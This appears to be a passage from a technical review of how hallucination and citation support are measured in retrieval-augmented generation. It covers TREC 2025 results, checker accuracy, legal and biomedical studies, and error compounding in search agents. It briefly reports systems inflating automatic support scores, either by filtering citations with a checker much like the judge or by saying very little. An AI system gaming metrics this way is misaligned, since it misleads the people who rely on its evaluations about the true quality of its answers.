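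A system can also get a high support score by saying very little. To prevent this, Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark disqualifies responses that do not properly address the request, even if the supplied document supports every claim in them.

### How well automatic checkers agree with people

Researchers can compare human and automatic checks on many systems through the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how trained assessors and an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, graded the same answers to 17 questions.

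The assessors and the model ranked the systems similarly overall, but the model gave every system that both had graded a higher weighted recall, by about 13 points out of 100 on average. The gap varied a lot. One system scored 48% with the assessors and 79% with the model, while another scored 54% and 60%. An automatic score is therefore a reasonable way to sort good systems from bad ones, but a poor estimate of the true rate of unsupported sentences.

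The scores are even less reliable when a system uses a similar checker to improve its own answers. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) describes a team that filtered its citations before submitting them to two TREC tasks. In one task, the support score from an automatic judge rose from 0.83 to 0.99 after filtering, and the team's methods scored almost the same. In the other, human assessors gave the methods precision scores of 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. The figures are not directly comparable because the tasks differed, but the paper acknowledges that its filter and the automatic judge were partly circular.

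### Checking answers before release

A builder can also run a checker on each answer before the user sees it. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) tests a cheap one. It uses the same contrast as context-aware decoding, but applies it to a finished answer. A language model reads the answer twice, once with the passages and once without, and the software computes for each sentence

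gap = (1/*n*) · Σ [log p(*y*_t | passages, earlier text) − log p(*y*_t | earlier text)]

where *n* is the number of tokens in the sentence and *y*_t is the token at position *t*. If the passages make a sentence much more likely, it probably draws on them. A small gap is a warning sign.

Bouke tested the method on three benchmarks that label unsupported sentences. RAGTruth contains summaries, descriptions of data and answers to questions, TofuEval contains summaries of meetings, and RAGBench contains short answers. RAGTruth is the only one in which people marked the exact unsupported parts of each answer. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the checker gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen unsupported sentence than to a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

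| Checker | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, with a 14-billion-parameter model | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The gap method still reached 0.717 on RAGTruth with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using about 1/47 of the judge's computation. MiniCheck needed less than twice the computation of this small version and was far more accurate, so it looks like the better choice for a builder who can run a separate trained model.

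All three did worst on short answers. A model can often produce a short factual answer from memory, so removing the passages barely lowers the answer's probability, and the gap method flags it even if a passage supports it. With near-miss passages, the opposite error, failing to flag an unsupported answer, matters more. If the prompt contains the employees' chapter, "sixteen weeks" becomes much more likely, and the false answer for the contractor looks well grounded. Bouke acknowledges that the method can miss unsupported sentences on the same topic as the passages.

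Even the judge's 0.853 is too low for automatic blocking. Suppose a checker of about this quality catches 80% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 25% of supported ones. If 100 sentences in 1,000 are unsupported, it flags 80 of those and 225 supported ones, so nearly three quarters of its flags are false alarms. Bouke recommends using the method to choose sentences for human review, not to block text on its own. The method can also point the reviewer to a passage. For 120 supported sentences, three annotators found that the suggested passage gave at least partial support in 82.5% of cases.

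The second detector, SIRG, examines the generator itself. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace how much each part of an answer drew on each part of the passages and on the answer's own earlier text. They found that hallucinated parts relied more on the earlier text. A small trained model classifies each part, and the system rejects the answer if the share of suspicious parts exceeds a threshold. At the strictest setting, the system rejects any answer that contains a suspicious part.

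| Answers tested | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama 7B | 73.6% | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| RAGTruth, Llama 13B | 78.5% | 85.5% | 81.8% |
| Dolly, Qwen2.5 3B | 72.1% | 95.5% | 82.2% |
| Dolly, Qwen2.5 7B | 84.2% | 96.0% | 89.7% |

SIRG had the highest F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of the methods compared, but it is unclear what the scores measure. The paper's discussion treats recall as the share of good answers that pass, but the figures for some older methods fit only the share of bad answers caught, so the comparison may mix the two. GPT-4 also provided the labels for Dolly, so those rows measure agreement with GPT-4. SIRG requires access to the generator's internal calculations, which rules it out for most commercial models.

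### Legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues collected the vendors' claims quoted at the start and also tested the products. They put just over 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and graded the responses by hand. A response counted as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, well above the claimed "nearly zero".

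These rates are shares of all queries, so refusals lower them. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI had a rate at the low end, about 17%, but it gave incomplete responses, many of them refusals, to more than 60% of the queries. It answered fewer than 40% completely, so over 40% of its complete answers must have been hallucinations.

The rates include both false and unsupported answers, and vendors have had two years to replace the models. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often than any of the tools, so the complete products did help. But Magesh and colleagues could not switch parts of a commercial product on and off, so they could not measure how much any reranker contributed.

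### Korean civil complaints

*Where Does Legal AI Fail?* (Kim and Lee, 2025) varied the parts of the pipeline and tested them on 1,039 real complaints to the South Korean government about tax and public finance, each with an official's reply. The study compared 12 configurations, combining three search methods, two rerankers and two generators. One reranker was a standard cross-encoder, and the other was the same model after further training on Korean legal questions. The generator received the top 20 documents and an instruction to rely strictly on relevant law and to explain what was missing if the documents were insufficient.

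GPT-4o compared each response with the official's reply. A response was correct if both its conclusion and its reasoning matched the reply, and incorrect if neither did. GPT-4o judged each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and the result was inconclusive if the verdicts differed. The rows with a reranker are averages over the three search methods.

| Generator | Reranker | Correct | Incorrect | Inconclusive |
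|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None, and no retrieval | 10.4% | 48.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 13.0% | 42.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-4o | Further trained | 13.5% | 42.7% | 43.8% |
| EXAONE-3.5 | None, and no retrieval | 9.5% | 58.6% | 31.9% |
| EXAONE-3.5 | Standard | 12.6% | 26.5% | 60.8% |
| EXAONE-3.5 | Further trained | 12.6% | 26.2% | 61.2% |

Retrieval more than halved the incorrect responses from EXAONE-3.5, a model built for Korean, but most of the responses that were no longer incorrect became inconclusive rather than correct. The search was also weak. For 52–56% of complaints, the first 200 results included none of the laws the official cited.

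Kim and Lee conclude that reranking is the dominant influence on reliability, based on a statistical model in which complaints with a better-ranked list tended to get better answers. In one configuration, the odds of a correct answer were about five times as high at an nDCG@20 of 1 as at 0. That does not show that the ranking caused the better answers, since a simple complaint may be easier both to search for and to answer. In a more direct comparison, from the table, the further training raised average nDCG@20 from 0.189 to 0.222, yet the answers hardly changed. All 12 configurations had a reranker, so the study cannot show what would happen without one.

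Their other main finding, that better retrieval can make answers worse, has even weaker support. They measured recall among the first 200 results, but the generator always received 20 documents, so higher recall did not increase the number of documents it received. Only four of the 36 relationships between recall and answer quality were statistically significant, and about two would be expected by chance.

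None of these figures is a rate of unsupported answers. GPT-4o saw the official's reply but not the retrieved laws, so it could judge whether an answer matched that reply but not whether the laws supported it. This also casts doubt on its diagnosis that over 70% of GPT-4o's incorrect answers came from misinterpreting the law rather than from poor retrieval.

### Biomedical questions

In the largest of these comparisons, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of medical questions. They tried four search methods on four collections, from research abstracts to Yahoo Answers, and gave the model five documents each time.

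The choice of model usually affected scores more than the retrieval method did. On questions with free-text answers, retrieval helped very little. The largest average gain was 1.2 points out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. On multiple-choice questions, retrieval often lowered scores. Mistral 7B scored 75.7% without retrieval and 68.6–72.3% with it, while the two largest models mostly stayed within a few points of their scores without retrieval.

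Many of these questions come from medical exams or popular health sites, and a model may be able to answer them without retrieval. Retrieval adds little in those cases, but it would be essential for questions about a private handbook. *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?* similarly found that four open models scored better without retrieval than with it.

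Nourbakhsh and colleagues then tried to separate the effects of search and reading. They chose 100 yes/no/maybe questions about medical research for which a language model judged that every search method had found enough information. They also tested these questions with 20 unrelated documents added. The table gives accuracy with BM25.

| Model | No retrieval | Sufficient documents | The same, plus 20 unrelated documents |
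|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

The middle column suggests that these models often fail to use good evidence, even at 72 billion parameters. The last column is harder to interpret, because all five models were right less than a third of the time, which is worse than picking one of the three options at random. They may have defaulted to "maybe" or failed to follow the required format, which would be less alarming than confidently choosing the wrong option.

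The study used no reranker and measured accuracy throughout, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be right without using the documents. *RAG in the Wild*, by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), tested rerankers on a large and varied collection and found that they added minimal value and that retrieval mainly helped smaller models. It also measured task performance rather than whether the retrieved documents supported the answers. The biomedical comparison described earlier, *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, isolated the effect of reranking, but its faithfulness score could not detect every unsupported claim.

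### Support scores at TREC 2025

TREC 2025 comes closest to having human judges measure support in complete systems. The systems answered long questions about several aspects of a subject, such as how sport affects society, in up to 400 words. They drew on a large collection of web pages and cited sources for each sentence. Assessors checked whether the first citation supported the sentence. They also measured coverage, the share of facts essential to a good answer that the response fully stated.

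| System | Support (weighted recall) | Coverage of essential facts |
|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 84% | 6% |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 79% | 19% |
| wingii-3-rl-refined | 69% | 18% |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | 48% | 29% |
| combined | 42% | 32% |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 37% | 37% |
| Kun-Third | 36% | 39% |

The system whose answers were best supported left out nearly everything a reader needed, and the one with the best coverage had a support score of only 36%. This resembles the trade-off between abstaining and answering, except that a system can also answer and still say too little.

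A score of 36% can reflect careless citation as well as unsupported claims, so the other 64% of the text was not necessarily invented. Partly supported sentences earn half a point, and a sentence can score zero even if its second citation or an uncited passage supports it. The systems also had no common instruction to abstain.

Some teams skipped the search and used a list of passages that the organisers had already retrieved and reranked. Even with this shared list, support ranged from 25% to 84%, so much of the variation arises after reranking. One cause may be the number of passages given to the generator. Two of the organisers' own entries, whose names suggest that the generator received 20 and 50 passages from this list, had precision scores of 51% and 34% respectively. Coverage, measured by an automatic check of which facts the answers contained, was 45% with 20 passages and only 47%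 with 50.

A team from MIT Lincoln Laboratory entered its pipeline with and without a reranker. Both versions split the question into smaller questions and searched for each one.

| | With reranker | Without reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the ranking (nDCG@30) | 0.625 | 0.605 |
| Coverage of essential facts (automatic check) | 47% | 48% |
| Weighted precision, human assessors | 37.4% | 38.9% |
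| Weighted precision, GPT-OSS 120B | 53.3% | 46.3% |

This is the most direct test of reranking in any of these evaluations, and it is inconclusive. The human assessors found 1.5 points less support with the reranker, a difference that could easily be chance on 17 questions, while the automatic judge found seven points more. The reranker also improved the ranking only slightly, so it had little opportunity to improve the answers. A builder who relied on the automatic judge would have concluded that reranking clearly reduced unsupported claims, but the human grades do not show that.

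### Agents that search repeatedly

Agents can find evidence that a single search misses. Wang, Conroy and colleagues, who built the LAS agents for TREC 2025, reported that their agents covered more facts and had better groundedness and citations than a traditional pipeline, but did worse on retrieval relevance and factual consistency. In the official results, one of these agents had the second-highest coverage of the 20 systems that assessors graded by hand on that measure, but its support score of 37% was below the middle of the field. An agent can also be better at recognizing when evidence is missing, as LogicalRAG was when its exact searches returned nothing.

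The danger is that an early mistake can shape everything that follows. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agentic retrieval, list compounding hallucination among the main risks. Their formal description of an agent shows how it can happen. After each step, the agent adds either a search result or its own conclusion to a working memory *M*:

*M*_next = *M* ∪ {search result or conclusion}

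The next action and the final answer both depend on *M*. This rule does not distinguish between facts from the documents and guesses by the model.

Suppose an agent working on the contractor question reads that "all staff in our European offices" get a benefit and concludes that Dublin contractors count as employees. It then searches for employees' parental leave and finds a clear passage that gives sixteen weeks. The last passage is genuine and the agent reads it correctly, but the answer is wrong because of a conclusion drawn two steps earlier. If each step had an independent 5% chance of adding an unsupported conclusion, nine steps would produce at least one in 37% of cases. This is only a rough illustration, because real errors are not independent and a later search can correct an earlier mistake.

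A fixed sequence of model calls can carry errors forward in the same way. Wu, Ko and colleagues, in *CFDA at TREC 2025 Retrieval-Augmented Generation Track (RAG)*, split each question into parts and generated a one-sentence answer to each part from that part's passages. A second model then combined these answers without seeing the passages, so it could not detect errors in the answers.

Another model compared each sentence in the final answer with the original passages and kept only the citations it classified as supporting. Yet human assessors gave the team's entries precision scores of 29–32%. Some entries may have used a different version of the method, but the scores suggest that the check was far too lenient. The check also removed only citations, not sentences, so a claim that failed it could stay in the answer without a source.

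Comparing the final answer with the original passages is still the right test for an agent. If the checker also accepts the agent's notes as evidence, the mistaken note that Dublin contractors are employees will appear to support "sixteen weeks".
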